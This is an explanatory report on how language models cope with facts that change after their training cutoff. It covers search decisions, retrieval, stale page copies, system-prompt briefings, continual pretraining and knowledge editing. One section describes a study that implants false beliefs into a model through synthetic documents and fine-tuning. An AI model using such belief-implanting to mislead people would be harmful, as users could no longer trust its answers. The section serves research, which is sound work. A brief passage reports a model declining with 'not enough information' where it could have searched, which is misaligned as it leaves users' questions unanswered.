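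Mistral Small ran a search for 20% of the news questions. It often chose "not enough information" instead, which avoids a wrong answer but leaves the user's question unanswered. The instructions differed slightly between products, and each question was run only once, so small differences between models mean little.

Most of these questions were also unlike questions about drifted facts. One asked which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on a given day. A model has no earlier answer to recall for that question, but it may have learned the name of a governor well before that governor left office. Missed searches could therefore be more common for drifted facts than these figures suggest.

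In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) recorded whether GPT-4o, an older product, searched the web when asked each of 400 questions, half of which had answers that can change. Its searches correlated more strongly with whether the answer could change (0.77) than with various measures of uncertainty (0.20 to 0.36). GPT-4o may have recognized changeable questions itself or followed instructions from OpenAI to search for them.

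Estimating how long an answer lasts is harder than recognizing that it can change. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes, from answers that change within an hour to those that never do. The best of six open models, Gemma 3 27B, chose the exact class 52% of the time and came within one class 79% of the time. The reference labels came from another language model, Llama 3.3, and matched the majority view of human annotators for 76% of a sample. The scores therefore measure agreement with reasonable estimates rather than observed lifespans.

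### Needless and missed searches

Products differ widely in how often they search the web. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 58%, Grok 4.3 for 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%.

The developer's instructions account for part of the difference in how often models search. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478. When they gave GPT-5.3-chat o4-mini's instructions, its searches rose only from 140 to 169, so most of the difference between these two comes from the models themselves.

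Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at judging when they don't need to search, because answers to the prompts where the models didn't search scored higher. But those prompts may have been easier. The researchers didn't repeat them with search switched on, which would have shown how many of the answers a search could have improved.

Wu, Lee and colleagues made that comparison in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026). They asked seven models to describe 500 people, places and other subjects from real chats, once without search, once with a compulsory search, and once with the choice left to the model. The table shows the factual accuracy of answers from four of the models on a scale from 0 to 1, with the percentage of questions searched in parentheses.

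| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

GPT-5.5 ran searches on nearly a third of the questions, with no benefit on average. It searched when it didn't need to and skipped questions where a search would have helped. GPT-OSS-120B searched about half as often as it should have, while Mistral never searched and Llama always did.

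The last column is an unfair standard, though, especially for GPT-5.5, whose answers vary between runs. Picking the better of two varying answers raises the score even if search makes no difference.

Searching too much can also do harm. When GPT-OSS-120B was forced to search, 32% of the answers that had been good without search got worse. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gradually raised the limit on OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19 rounds of searching per question. Its accuracy on answerable questions peaked at around 7 rounds and then leveled off, while the cost per correct response kept rising. Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. But the models got worse at recognizing questions that have no answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, and handled 47.7% of them correctly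 with search, down from 54.7% without it.

An internal signal can improve these decisions a little. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the activations of six open models to predict which questions each model would answer poorly on its own. For most models, this worked better than asking the model whether it needed help. When the models could search for only 20% of the questions, using the classifiers to choose which ones raised accuracy by 0.01 to 0.03 for five models and lowered it by 0.02 for GPT-OSS-120B. The classifiers predict poor answers of any kind, not just those caused by expired facts.

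### Questions that hide their dependence on time

The word "current" in "Who is the current governor?" shows that the answer may change, but "How many works has Stephen King written?" has no such cue. A classifier that Pletenev and colleagues trained to spot changeable questions misclassified its answer as permanent, and did the same with a question about the most popular social network in the world. For questions about a person's career, the right classification can depend on whether the person is still alive, which may also have changed since the cutoff.

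Some answers also change faster at some times than at others. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games, then stays the same until the next Games. Piryani and colleagues described two situations for each such question and asked Gemma 3 how long the answer would last in each. It was right 47% of the time in one situation and 45% in the other, but it was right in both for only 14.8% of the questions, compared with the 21% expected if the two results were independent. This suggests that the model often gave similar estimates for both situations.

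The German tenant's question about whether an email is enough to contest an eviction combines almost every difficulty. It contains no word that refers to time. The old rule stood for years, so its expected lifespan is long, and the training text repeats it so often that the model has little reason to be uncertain. All of these signs favor answering from memory.

The possible harm can justify a search even when the rule probably hasn't changed. Suppose the rule has a 2% chance of having changed since the cutoff, a search would correct the answer half the time, and a wrong answer would cost the tenant €10,000. The search is then worth €100 on average and costs perhaps a few cents. For a pub quiz question with the same 2% risk, a search might not be worth the wait.

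## Search, retrieval and briefings as a remedy

Anne Hidalgo stopped being mayor of Paris on 28 March 2026. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model with a stated cutoff of January 2026, would probably still name her if asked who the mayor is. The standard remedy is retrieval: when the user asks a question, a program fetches documents and places them in the model's context.

The model writes a search query, a search engine finds and ranks pages, and another program turns some of those pages into text. The model then has to reconcile the text with what it learned in training. Hidalgo's name can get back into the answer at any of these steps.

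### Writing the query

A query can contain the outdated answer. "Mayor of Paris" will probably bring up the new mayor, but "Anne Hidalgo mayor's office contact" will mostly bring up pages from her years in the post.

*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) logged the searches of models that later recommended people who had died or left office. Some models had searched for a person's recent public appearances or official acts. The deaths and departures were only months old, so these searches often returned activity from before the change, which suggested the person was still alive or in office.

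Searches can also fail because agents mishandle dates. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) sorts more than 7,000 failed attempts into seven kinds. In one kind, agents searched for a literal date and missed data published under relative terms such as "yesterday", or they found the date of a past event and treated it as the current date. In another 20% of the failures, agents relied on the short excerpts in the search results and never opened the authoritative page.

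### Finding and ranking pages

An old page about the mayor of Paris matches a search query as well as a new one does. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how often search returns outdated pages as a result. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from 2024 to find facts that had changed, and had language models write a question about each, with both the current and the outdated answer. They then loaded old and new versions of the articles into their own search engine.

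| Ranking method | Current answer in the top five | Outdated answer in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the query | 87% | 88% |
| Match, with older pages marked down | 70% | 50% |

Ranking older pages lower removed many outdated answers, but it also pushed some correct ones out of the top five. A page with the current answer can be months old, and newer pages on related subjects may rank above it. The test is also harder than an ordinary web search in one respect, because its outdated pages are earlier versions of the same articles and have almost the same wording as the current ones.

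Language models now rank some search results, and they may favor recent dates too much. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), Fang, Tao and colleagues had seven models rank 100 passages for each of 129 queries. They then added false publication dates one year apart, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the last. When the models ranked the dated passages, the average date in the top ten moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the set of queries, and one passage moved 95 places.

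The average effect is smaller than that extreme case suggests. Neighboring passages were dated one year apart, so even the largest shift means the new top ten came from about five places further down on average. Some of this movement may be ordinary reshuffling, because the oldest passages started at the top and any passage that moved into the top ten had to be newer than the one it replaced. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the larger ones were generally less affected.

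A preference for recent dates helps when someone wants to know who is mayor today, but it hurts when the question is about the mayor in 2019. Prior and colleagues saw web search favor current German law for old cases. *LifeSearch* (2026) reports a similar problem in newer research agents, which sometimes used current web data even though the task specified an earlier cutoff. Website owners can also exploit the preference, because correcting a typo is enough to reset a page's "last updated" date. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research that found most updates are minor.

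### Turning the page into text

The text that reaches the model can differ from the page a person sees. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put secret codes on test pages and asked AI search services about them between September and November 2026. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's services all found codes in a page's ordinary text, but none found codes in scripts or in JSON-LD, a block of structured data that browsers don't display.

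Many sites put an article's publication date in a JSON-LD block. About 40% of the popular homepages the researchers checked contained JSON-LD. The researchers tested codes rather than dates, but if the services discard the whole block, the model may receive a page without its date even when a search engine can date it precisely.

An undated page can be worse than a clearly old one. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes an undated post that misled an agent by quoting a price from another day. Limiting a search to a range of dates isn't a reliable safeguard, since an old web address may now show updated content.

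The service may also supply a copy of a page that it stored earlier. Chen and colleagues changed their test pages and kept asking about them. OpenAI's service began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's kept giving outdated ones for a day or more. When OpenAI's service had fetched the new version, about 60% of its answers still reflected the old one. The answers did not show how old the copy was.

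For public data that changes every few minutes, such as a running count of earthquakes, Google's service was almost always current. OpenAI's was typically about an hour behind, xAI's eight hours and Anthropic's eleven. An eleven-hour lag matters a great deal for a storm warning, but rarely for the name of the mayor of Paris, except around a handover.

### When old and new passages disagree

The context might now hold a February article that calls Hidalgo the mayor and an April article that names her successor. Ouyang and colleagues tested this kind of conflict. They gave the model the current date and the date each passage was last modified, and instructed it to prioritize the newest information. The table compares two sets of four passages. The first set has one passage with the correct answer and three irrelevant ones. In the second, an outdated passage replaces one of the irrelevant ones.

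| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 81% | 5% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 69% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

In the remaining cases, the model expressed uncertainty. One outdated passage therefore tripled the strongest model's rate of wrong answers, even though the model also had the correct passage and all the dates.

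The order of the passages also mattered. When the context held only the newer, correct passage and the outdated one, Llama 70B was right 90% of the time with the newer passage first and 75% with it last. Qwen did better with the newer passage last, at 70% compared with 42%. Sorting passages by date to suit one model could therefore make another less accurate.

Models sometimes used a passage even after recognizing it as outdated. When Llama 70B identified the old passage as outdated but failed to identify the new one as current, it still answered incorrectly 36% of the time. The models tested are small by current standards, and no one has published the same test on the assistants of late 2026.

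More recent agents also have trouble using what they find. *SearchAuditor* (2026) examined failed searches by eight agents and found that only 22.8% of the failures happened because the agent never retrieved the decisive evidence. The agents that searched most had fewer failures of that kind, but a larger share of their failures came from mishandling candidate answers or neglecting part of the question.

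### How far a model should follow documents

FreshQA, from 2023, has 600 questions sorted by how quickly their answers change. The same paper proposed FreshPrompt, which inserts Google results into the model's prompt. ClashEval, from 2024, tested how models respond when the documents they are given are wrong. It altered facts in the documents by varying amounts, and models often gave up their own correct answer for the altered one. They did so less often when the alteration was implausible or when they had been confident in their original answer.

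A model that follows documents more readily accepts more true updates and more false ones. Let t be how often it follows the document when the two disagree, and u the share of disagreements in which the document is right. If the remembered answer is right whenever the document is wrong, then in these cases

accuracy = t · u + (1 − t) · (1 − u).

Following documents more often raises accuracy if u is above one half and lowers it otherwise.

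The value of u depends on the kind of fact. Suppose a remembered answer was right at the cutoff, the fact has changed since with probability d, and a document is wrong with probability e. Ignoring the rare cases in which both sources are wrong, the odds that the document is right in a disagreement are

d(1 − e) : (1 − d)e.

If documents are wrong 5% of the time, whether a model should trust one that contradicts it depends on d, the chance that the model's own answer is out of date. For an office that people hold for four years on average, d is 22% after one year, and the document is right in about 84% of disagreements. For a birthplace, d might be 0.1%, because records are occasionally corrected, and the document is right in only about 2% of disagreements. A model should therefore usually accept a document that names a new mayor of Paris and doubt one that gives a different birthplace for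 Napoleon.

Models in 2025 did not make this distinction well. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 254 questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results. DeepSeek-R1 received Google results through FreshPrompt, while GPT-4.1 used ChatGPT's own search. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| How fast the answer changes | DeepSeek-R1, no search | DeepSeek-R1, search | GPT-4.1, no search | GPT-4.1, search |
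|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 32.9 | 15.2 | 21.5 | 17.7 |
| Over several years | 24.3 | 9.9 | 18.0 | 24.3 |
| Within a year | 6.2 | 7.8 | 1.6 | 17.2 |

Search made GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 worse on permanent facts and better on the fastest-changing ones. Overall, it improved GPT-4.1's score and lowered DeepSeek-R1's considerably. Pham and colleagues think training a model to search works better than pasting results into its prompt. Their comparison supports this, because GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points with ChatGPT's search but lost slightly with FreshPrompt, which puts search results in the prompt.

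The researchers chose questions that produce bad search results, so these figures overstate how much search harms answers to everyday questions. They later tested GPT-5 on the same set, and its score rose from 37.8% to 63.8% with search. Some of that gain could come from the model finding the published questions online.

### Facts in the system prompt

A developer can also put new information into the model's context without a search. Anthropic does this in the standing instructions for its chat apps. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has a slot for the current date and time and gives the model's reliable cutoff as the end of May 2026. It tells the model to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would when talking to someone on the current date.

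When asked about current officeholders, Opus 5 is instructed to give its latest information, say that it may be outdated, and suggest a web search. This can't give the model a new mayor's name, but it can change how the model presents the old one. Opus 5 is also told not to confirm or deny events after its knowledge cutoff that it can't verify. An instruction like this might have prevented ChatGPT from flatly denying Nicolás Maduro's capture.

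The prompt also updates individual facts. In its list of Anthropic's current models, Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 between the versions of 30 October and 9 November. The prompt also includes a notice about June 2026, when Anthropic suspended access to two models for almost three weeks because of US export controls. Opus 5's training text ends before that, and according to the prompt, "Claude knows about them only from this notice". The notice instructs the model not to deny the suspension and to look for newer information if it can. The programmer Willison quoted the notice in August as a way to keep Claude from giving incorrect answers about the controls.

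Some of the prompt's corrections cover changes from before the cutoff. For example, it directs people who need help with an eating disorder to a different organization's helpline because NEDA's has permanently closed. Anthropic probably repeats this because so much older text still recommends NEDA, and because sending someone in distress to a closed helpline could do real harm.

Briefings can also go out of date. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, describes that model as the most advanced one generally available, which stopped being true about ten weeks later. The Opus 5 prompt says that some questions to Fable models go to Opus 5 instead and calls this "very recent!" The remark has no date, so the model can't work out when it stops being true. A briefing would be safer with a date on every item.

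The larger limitation is that a briefing covers only some of what has changed. The Opus 5 prompt is mostly about behavior, and its new facts mainly concern Anthropic's own products. It doesn't name the mayor of Paris or any other current officeholder.

A developer could write a much longer briefing on the state of the world. The export-control notice takes about 140 words, most of them instructions. A hundred notices of that length would come to 14,000 words, or about 25,000 tokens at the rate Anthropic gives for Fable 5.1. They would fit easily into a million-token context, but the model would have to process them in every conversation, even when they were irrelevant. They also wouldn't help a user who asked about a change they didn't cover.

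Briefings are probably most useful for changes that affect many answers. For example, a line stating that attackers now use AI agents to find unpatched computers could improve advice about update schedules, passwords, backups and suspicious logs, even if it mentions none of them, whereas each line in a list of new mayors corrects only one answer. The line about attackers might also prompt the model to search when it otherwise wouldn't, though this is untested.

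### The case that search is enough

One could reasonably argue that search has largely solved the problem for current assistants. Phukan and colleagues tested eight models from 2026 on deaths and departures after their cutoffs. When asked direct questions, such as whether Anne Hidalgo was still mayor, models at high reasoning effort were right about deaths at least 96.5% of the time in nearly every setup. They did about as well on departures, apart from two models in their own products.

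Models have also improved quickly at harder searches. Pham and colleagues selected 111 of their questions partly because GPT-4.1 failed them on every attempt, even with browsing. GPT-5 with search answered 43.2% of these correctly. Human researchers averaged 38.8% on a sample from the wider set, with 15 minutes per question and unrestricted use of Google. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 90.8% on an agentic search benchmark.

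On this view, a model doesn't need to memorize this week's news any more than a librarian does, as long as it looks it up. Many of the embarrassing failures came from products that didn't search or searched badly. If a model names the wrong pope because it didn't search, the developer can fix the product by turning search on or changing the instructions. Some errors remain when sources conflict, but people make those too.

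The argument is strong for explicit questions about well-covered facts. If someone asks a leading assistant "Who is the mayor of Paris?" and it has search and enough time to reason, an old cutoff should rarely matter.

### Cost and models without search

The user needs a product that searches thoroughly. In a test setup with a shared search tool, GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort ran no search on 58.5% of a set of requests affected by a death. At high effort, it searched on 97.5% of them, with a median of 16 queries. Users of free or fast versions may get something closer to the low-effort setting.

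Reading pages costs money too. Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's basic fetching tool used about 760,000 tokens for a two-megabyte page, and that the count grew roughly in line with page size. OpenAI's token use stayed within a limited range, and its service still found every code. xAI's token use was also limited, but its service read only the first half megabyte, so it would have missed an update at the bottom of a very long page. For small pages, a failed attempt to open one cost nearly as much as a successful one.

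Some uses of language models don't involve search. A hospital may run a model on a closed network, and a phone may run one without a connection. Companies also send models millions of routine texts to classify or summarize, and running a search for each would be too slow.

These uses often lack the briefing as well. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to the company's chat instructions don't apply to its developer service, so a business that builds on Claude has to write its own instructions. The published prompts are for some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic does not publish the versions for chats with search, and Willison (2026) notes that it doesn't publish those for Claude Code or Cowork either.

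Even a model with search can't open every page. Anthropic says its fetcher respects robots.txt, a file where a website lists what automated programs may read. If the page with the new answer is blocked, the model has to use a second-hand source or rely on what it learned in training.

### Assumptions that nobody thinks to check

The most serious objection is that a request may not mention the fact that has changed. Someone planning a summit on walkable cities might ask which mayors of European capitals could sign a pledge on behalf of their cities. Anne Hidalgo is an obvious suggestion because Paris is well known for the idea, but she is no longer its mayor.

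Phukan and colleagues built their benchmark from requests like this. They took 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026 and had a model write five requests for recommendations about each, without naming the person. They ran each request three times with search off and kept it only if the tested model recommended the person every time. With search on, an answer counted as correct if it no longer recommended that person. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the six models tested with their own companies' search tools, at high reasoning effort.

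| Model | Deaths, asked directly | Deaths, not mentioned | Departures, asked directly | Departures, not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 92 | 99 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 88 | 100 | 86 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100 | 73 | 99 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97 | 69 | 96 | 86 |
| GLM-5.1 | 99 | 65 | 91 | 75 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86 | 35 | 90 | 72 |

The median drop was 27.5 percentage points for deaths and 15 for departures. At low effort, the drops were 40.5 and 18.7 points. One request was for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a new book. Tony Hoare was an obvious choice, but he had died in March. In another of the researchers' examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro included the Bayeux Tapestry Museum in a travel plan for Normandy. The museum is closed until October 2027, and the same model found this out at once when asked whether it was open.

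Most of the models' mistakes about deaths occurred because they never ran a search that could have revealed the death. This was true of at least 75% of these failures in 13 of 15 setups with a shared search tool. The instructions gave the date and the model's cutoff, and told the model to search before answering questions that might depend on time. The models apparently didn't treat a request for someone to write a foreword as that kind of question.

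This seems to contradict *SearchAuditor*, where a lack of evidence caused fewer than a quarter of the failures. The results probably differ because the agents had to find different things. An agent looking for a specific answer searches for evidence, and its difficulty is using that evidence well. An agent recommending a speaker may assume the speaker is alive and never check.

The benchmark is demanding because these models would have got almost every request wrong without search. Opus 4.7's score of 69% therefore means that search corrected more than two thirds of what would almost certainly have been mistakes. Ordinary requests depend on a recent death much less often. GPT-5.4's results also show that a model can close most of the gap by checking more, and newer models may do better still.

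Checking everything would be expensive, though. Suppose an answer recommends k people and depends on m facts about each. If a share q of the candidates turn out to be unsuitable, the model has to find and check replacements, which brings the total to about

k · m / (1 − q).

Checking three facts about each of five speakers takes 15 checks, or about 17 if one candidate in ten fails and has to be replaced. The number of facts matters more than the replacements, and nobody can list every relevant fact. A speaker has to be alive, in office, free to travel, on speaking terms with the organizers and not under indictment.

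Phukan and colleagues suggest checking assumptions selectively, based on how likely each one is to be outdated and how much harm the error would cause, as with any search. Models already seem to consider the likelihood, since they check whether someone is still in office more often than whether that person is still alive.

Even careful checking can miss the change that matters. The researchers imagine someone asking where to go on safari next month, after a drought has driven the animals away from the best-known reserve. The model confirms that the reserve is open and recommends it.

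## Updating the model itself

Search can't correct an assumption that a model never checks. A model trained on newer text would be less likely to suggest Anne Hidalgo as a current mayor, even without searching. Developers can put newer knowledge into a model's weights by retraining it from scratch, continuing its pretraining, fine-tuning it on new documents, or editing single facts. The amount of text required can range from little more than a sentence for an edit to trillions of tokens for retraining.

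### Retraining from scratch

To retrain a model, the developer collects text up to a newer date, sets every weight to a random value, and repeats all of pretraining and post-training. Most of the computation goes into relearning things that haven't changed, such as French grammar and the boiling point of water. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) puts the original pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, at about 15 trillion tokens.

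Even this doesn't guarantee current answers, because new crawls still contain old copies of web pages.

### Continual pretraining, forgetting and replay

Continual pretraining trains a model's existing weights further on newer text. Any weight can change, but the model has already learned grammar and most of its facts, so the developer needs far less text than for training from scratch.

Training a model on new text risks catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the problem to research from 1989, which found that training a neural network on one thing after another could overwrite what it had learned first. Each weight contributes to many facts, and when training adjusts the weights to predict a new page better, it doesn't check whether the model can still predict the old pages.

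The usual protection is replay, in which the developer mixes old text with the new. Suppose the budget for month t is B tokens and a share α of them comes from that month. If the earlier months divide the rest equally, each contributes

(1 − α)B / (t − 1)

tokens. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, compared different shares using 114 crawls by Common Crawl, dated May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from the first crawl, then updated it 113 times, always in order. In the longer runs, each update used about 2.9 billion tokens.

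For comparison, the researchers trained seven models from scratch, roughly two years apart, and used the latest one available for each month. The table shows the difference between each method's perplexity (lower is better) and that of a model trained from scratch on all the months together.

| Method | Total tokens | Text from earlier months | Text from the newest month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates with new text only | 440 billion | +8.5% | −1.1% |
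| Updates with half new text, half replay | 440 billion | +0.7% | +0.7% |
| The same, with learning rates that shrink over the years | 440 billion | −0.2% | +1.6% |
| Updates with equal shares from every month so far | 440 billion | +0.1% | +4.5% |
| Retraining every two years | 1.16 trillion | −0.3% | +3.8% |

Without replay, the model forgot a good deal of older text. Giving each month an equal share of the tokens prevented that but left little room for new text, with less than 1% of the tokens coming from the newest month by the last update. Using replay for half the tokens, with shrinking learning rates, nearly matched the retrained models on older text and beat them on new text, with 2.6 times less computation. The retrained models did worse on new text partly because the latest one could be almost two years old.

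Continual training uses fewer tokens overall only if a developer needs a whole series of models. The last of the seven retrained models used 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continual run, so a developer who wanted just one up-to-date model in July 2024 would have used fewer tokens by starting from scratch. When the continual run was also limited to 220 billion tokens, its perplexity on older text stayed about 2.5% higher.

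Another drawback of replay is that it brings back the text that made the model outdated. If a city's former mayor appears in old crawls as often as the current mayor appears in new ones, a half-and-half mix shows the model both names equally often. The researchers found signs of this in software documentation. Half replay lowered perplexity by roughly 3% on the current documentation of NumPy, a library from 1995, but raised it by roughly 3% on that of PyTorch, a library from 2016. A single replay share is therefore unlikely to suit every subject.

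Li, Armandpour and colleagues couldn't find versions of their dated tests that measured accuracy reliably, so those tests rely on perplexity.

### What six open models gained

Öncel and colleagues measured accuracy after continuing to pretrain six open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on educational web pages crawled after each model's cutoff. Their smaller collection had 6 billion tokens, about 1/2,500 of the number originally used to pretrain Llama 3.1 8B, and worked about as well as one with 40 billion. Each run fit on a single machine with eight data-center chips.

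The researchers tested the models on the news questions in Daily Oracle. Five of the six improved on events after their original cutoff, and the average score rose by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average for earlier events rose by 0.027, which the researchers attribute to accidental replay, because 60% to 70% of the web addresses in the new crawls had already appeared in older ones. Average accuracy on 13 general tests changed by at most 0.01 for any model.

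These averages hide losses on individual questions. On true/false questions about newer events, OLMo2-7B went from wrong to right on 25.3% and from right to wrong on 13.1%. Some of these changes are luck, since a model that guessed both times would go from right to wrong on about a quarter of such questions.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from learning new facts. To check for memorization, the researchers wrote more questions from pages published after the training text ended. The average score on these rose by 0.028, although no model could have learned the answers. Newer background knowledge probably made later events easier to guess, but extra training on good educational text might improve scores on any quiz. The best sign of real updating is that the retrained models' advantage over the originals grew as the questions became more recent.

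A developer also has to choose the learning rate, which controls how strongly each page changes the weights. The best rate for learning new facts differed by a factor of about ten from the best rate for preserving general ability.

### Fine-tuning on new documents

A developer who wants to add a few particular facts can have another model write documents about them and fine-tune on those. This kind of training often leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. In the most common method, LoRA, a layer's weight matrix W becomes

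W + BA,

where B and A are two narrow matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the narrow side of B and A is 16, the correction has 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to implant false facts, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each fact, the researchers started from a detailed description of a world where it was true. A language model then planned, wrote and revised news stories, textbooks and academic papers set in that world. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a special tag on the synthetic documents, the model was too prone to mention the implanted fact when asked about something else.

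The researchers measured what they call "belief depth". They checked whether the model used the false temperature when writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They told the model that its training had included something false, and they had another model argue with it for four turns. They also used probes to test whether the model's activations for the implanted statement resembled those for true statements.

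Most implanted facts passed most of these tests. The main exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. Stating the fact in the system prompt also affected the model's work on practical tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. AlphaEdit, a 2025 knowledge-editing method, did poorly throughout.

Real updates are probably easier to implant than most of these facts. False events set after the cutoff were among the most successfully implanted, since no earlier training text contradicted them. After fine-tuning, the model declined 20% of open questions about such events because of its cutoff, down from 50%. But the original model already favored many of these events because they were plausible. A fact that has changed should be somewhat harder to replace, because the training text contains the old answer.

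The method would need four million documents for a hundred updates, at 40,000 each, although fewer might be enough. A system prompt could state the same updates in far less text.

Later updates can also undo earlier ones. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one after another. The final model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts when the training repeated each fact in the same two formats, and 46% when the training used 24 varied examples per fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences.

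How well the model retained a fact depended on how the researchers taught the later ones. In a follow-up, they taught the model one fact and then ten more. It correctly answered 44% to 48% of the questions about the first fact when the later training was varied, and 8% to 9% when it was repetitive. How they taught the first fact made no clear difference.

The forgotten facts were still partly stored in the weights. Among facts taught by repetition that the model now got wrong on every question, a median of 69% of the original gain in the statement's log-probability remained. An outdated answer could remain in the same way after an update appears to have replaced it.

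*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) reports that distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's output, added knowledge steadily but struggled to update outdated facts. Reinforcement learning while the model is in use handled updates best but was sensitive to errors in the reward.

### How ROME edits one association

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME, the best-known method of knowledge editing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To find out where GPT-2 XL stores facts, they gave it sentences to complete, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is Seattle. They scrambled the model's representation of "Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely, and then restored the original activations one at a time. Some of the activations that raised its probability the most were in the middle layers, at the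 last token of the subject's name.

ROME treats part of one such layer as a lookup table. A list of numbers k that represents the subject goes in, is multiplied by the weight matrix W, and comes out as a list v that carries information about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method has three steps:

1. Find k by averaging the layer's input for "Space Needle" over a set of short random contexts.
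2. Search for a new output v* that makes the model complete the sentence with "Paris" but still describe the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.
3. Replace W with

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k.

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v* − Wk), which equals v*, so the subject now leads to the new answer. The matrix C summarizes the inputs this layer receives from Wikipedia text, and including it keeps the effect on other facts small. On a standard test with 10,000 facts, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time.

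### What an edit misses after a change of president

Suppose a model's training text ends in early 2024, and a developer edits the model to answer that the president of the United States is Donald Trump, who took office on 20 January 2025. Many of the model's other answers depend on who is president.

| Question in February 2025 | Model's old answer | Right answer | What the model needs besides the edit |
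|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the first lady? | Jill Biden | Melania Trump | The name of Trump's wife, which it has learned |
| What office does Donald Trump hold? | None | President | The edited fact in reverse |
| Who is the vice president? | Kamala Harris | JD Vance | New information |
| Who is the treasury secretary? | Janet Yellen | Scott Bessent | New information |
| Is the US leaving the Paris climate agreement? | No | Yes | New information, or a guess from Trump's first term |
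| Who was president in 2022? | Joe Biden | Joe Biden | Nothing, as the answer should stay the same |

ROME changes what the layer produces for "the United States". A question that begins with Trump's name gives the layer a different input, so the edit may not affect the answer. No editing method can derive the treasury secretary's name from the president's, so the developer would have to find and edit every such fact separately.

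In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested the consequences a model could infer from an edit. They made thousands of edits to models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA and asked an average of about 19 to 27 follow-up questions per edit, depending on the kind of fact. They counted only successful edits and only questions about facts the model had already learned.

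Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66% across three editing methods, including ROME. ROME's accuracy was 38% on questions that required GPT-2 to combine the edited fact with another fact about the new name, such as the first lady question. It was also 38% on facts about the edited subject that should have stayed the same, all of which GPT-2 had answered correctly before the edits.

Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better, beating ROME by an average of 29 percentage points for LLaMA. These models are now obsolete, but AlphaEdit's poor results in 2025 suggest that the problem has persisted. Attempts to edit a model's idea of the current year had a similar problem, because they changed the year it stated but not its verb tenses.

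### Half a million edits

A real update would have to change far more facts than who is president. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and turned the differences into 506,035 question-answer pairs. They applied these updates in sequence to five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

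ROME and two related methods collapsed within the first few hundred edits. Each edit disturbs other facts slightly, and the damage probably accumulates. Wikidata produced over 3,300 of these updates a day on average, so a few hundred edits cover only two or three hours of updates. WISE, a method designed for long series of edits, avoided a collapse, but its accuracy returned to its original level within 10,000 edits.

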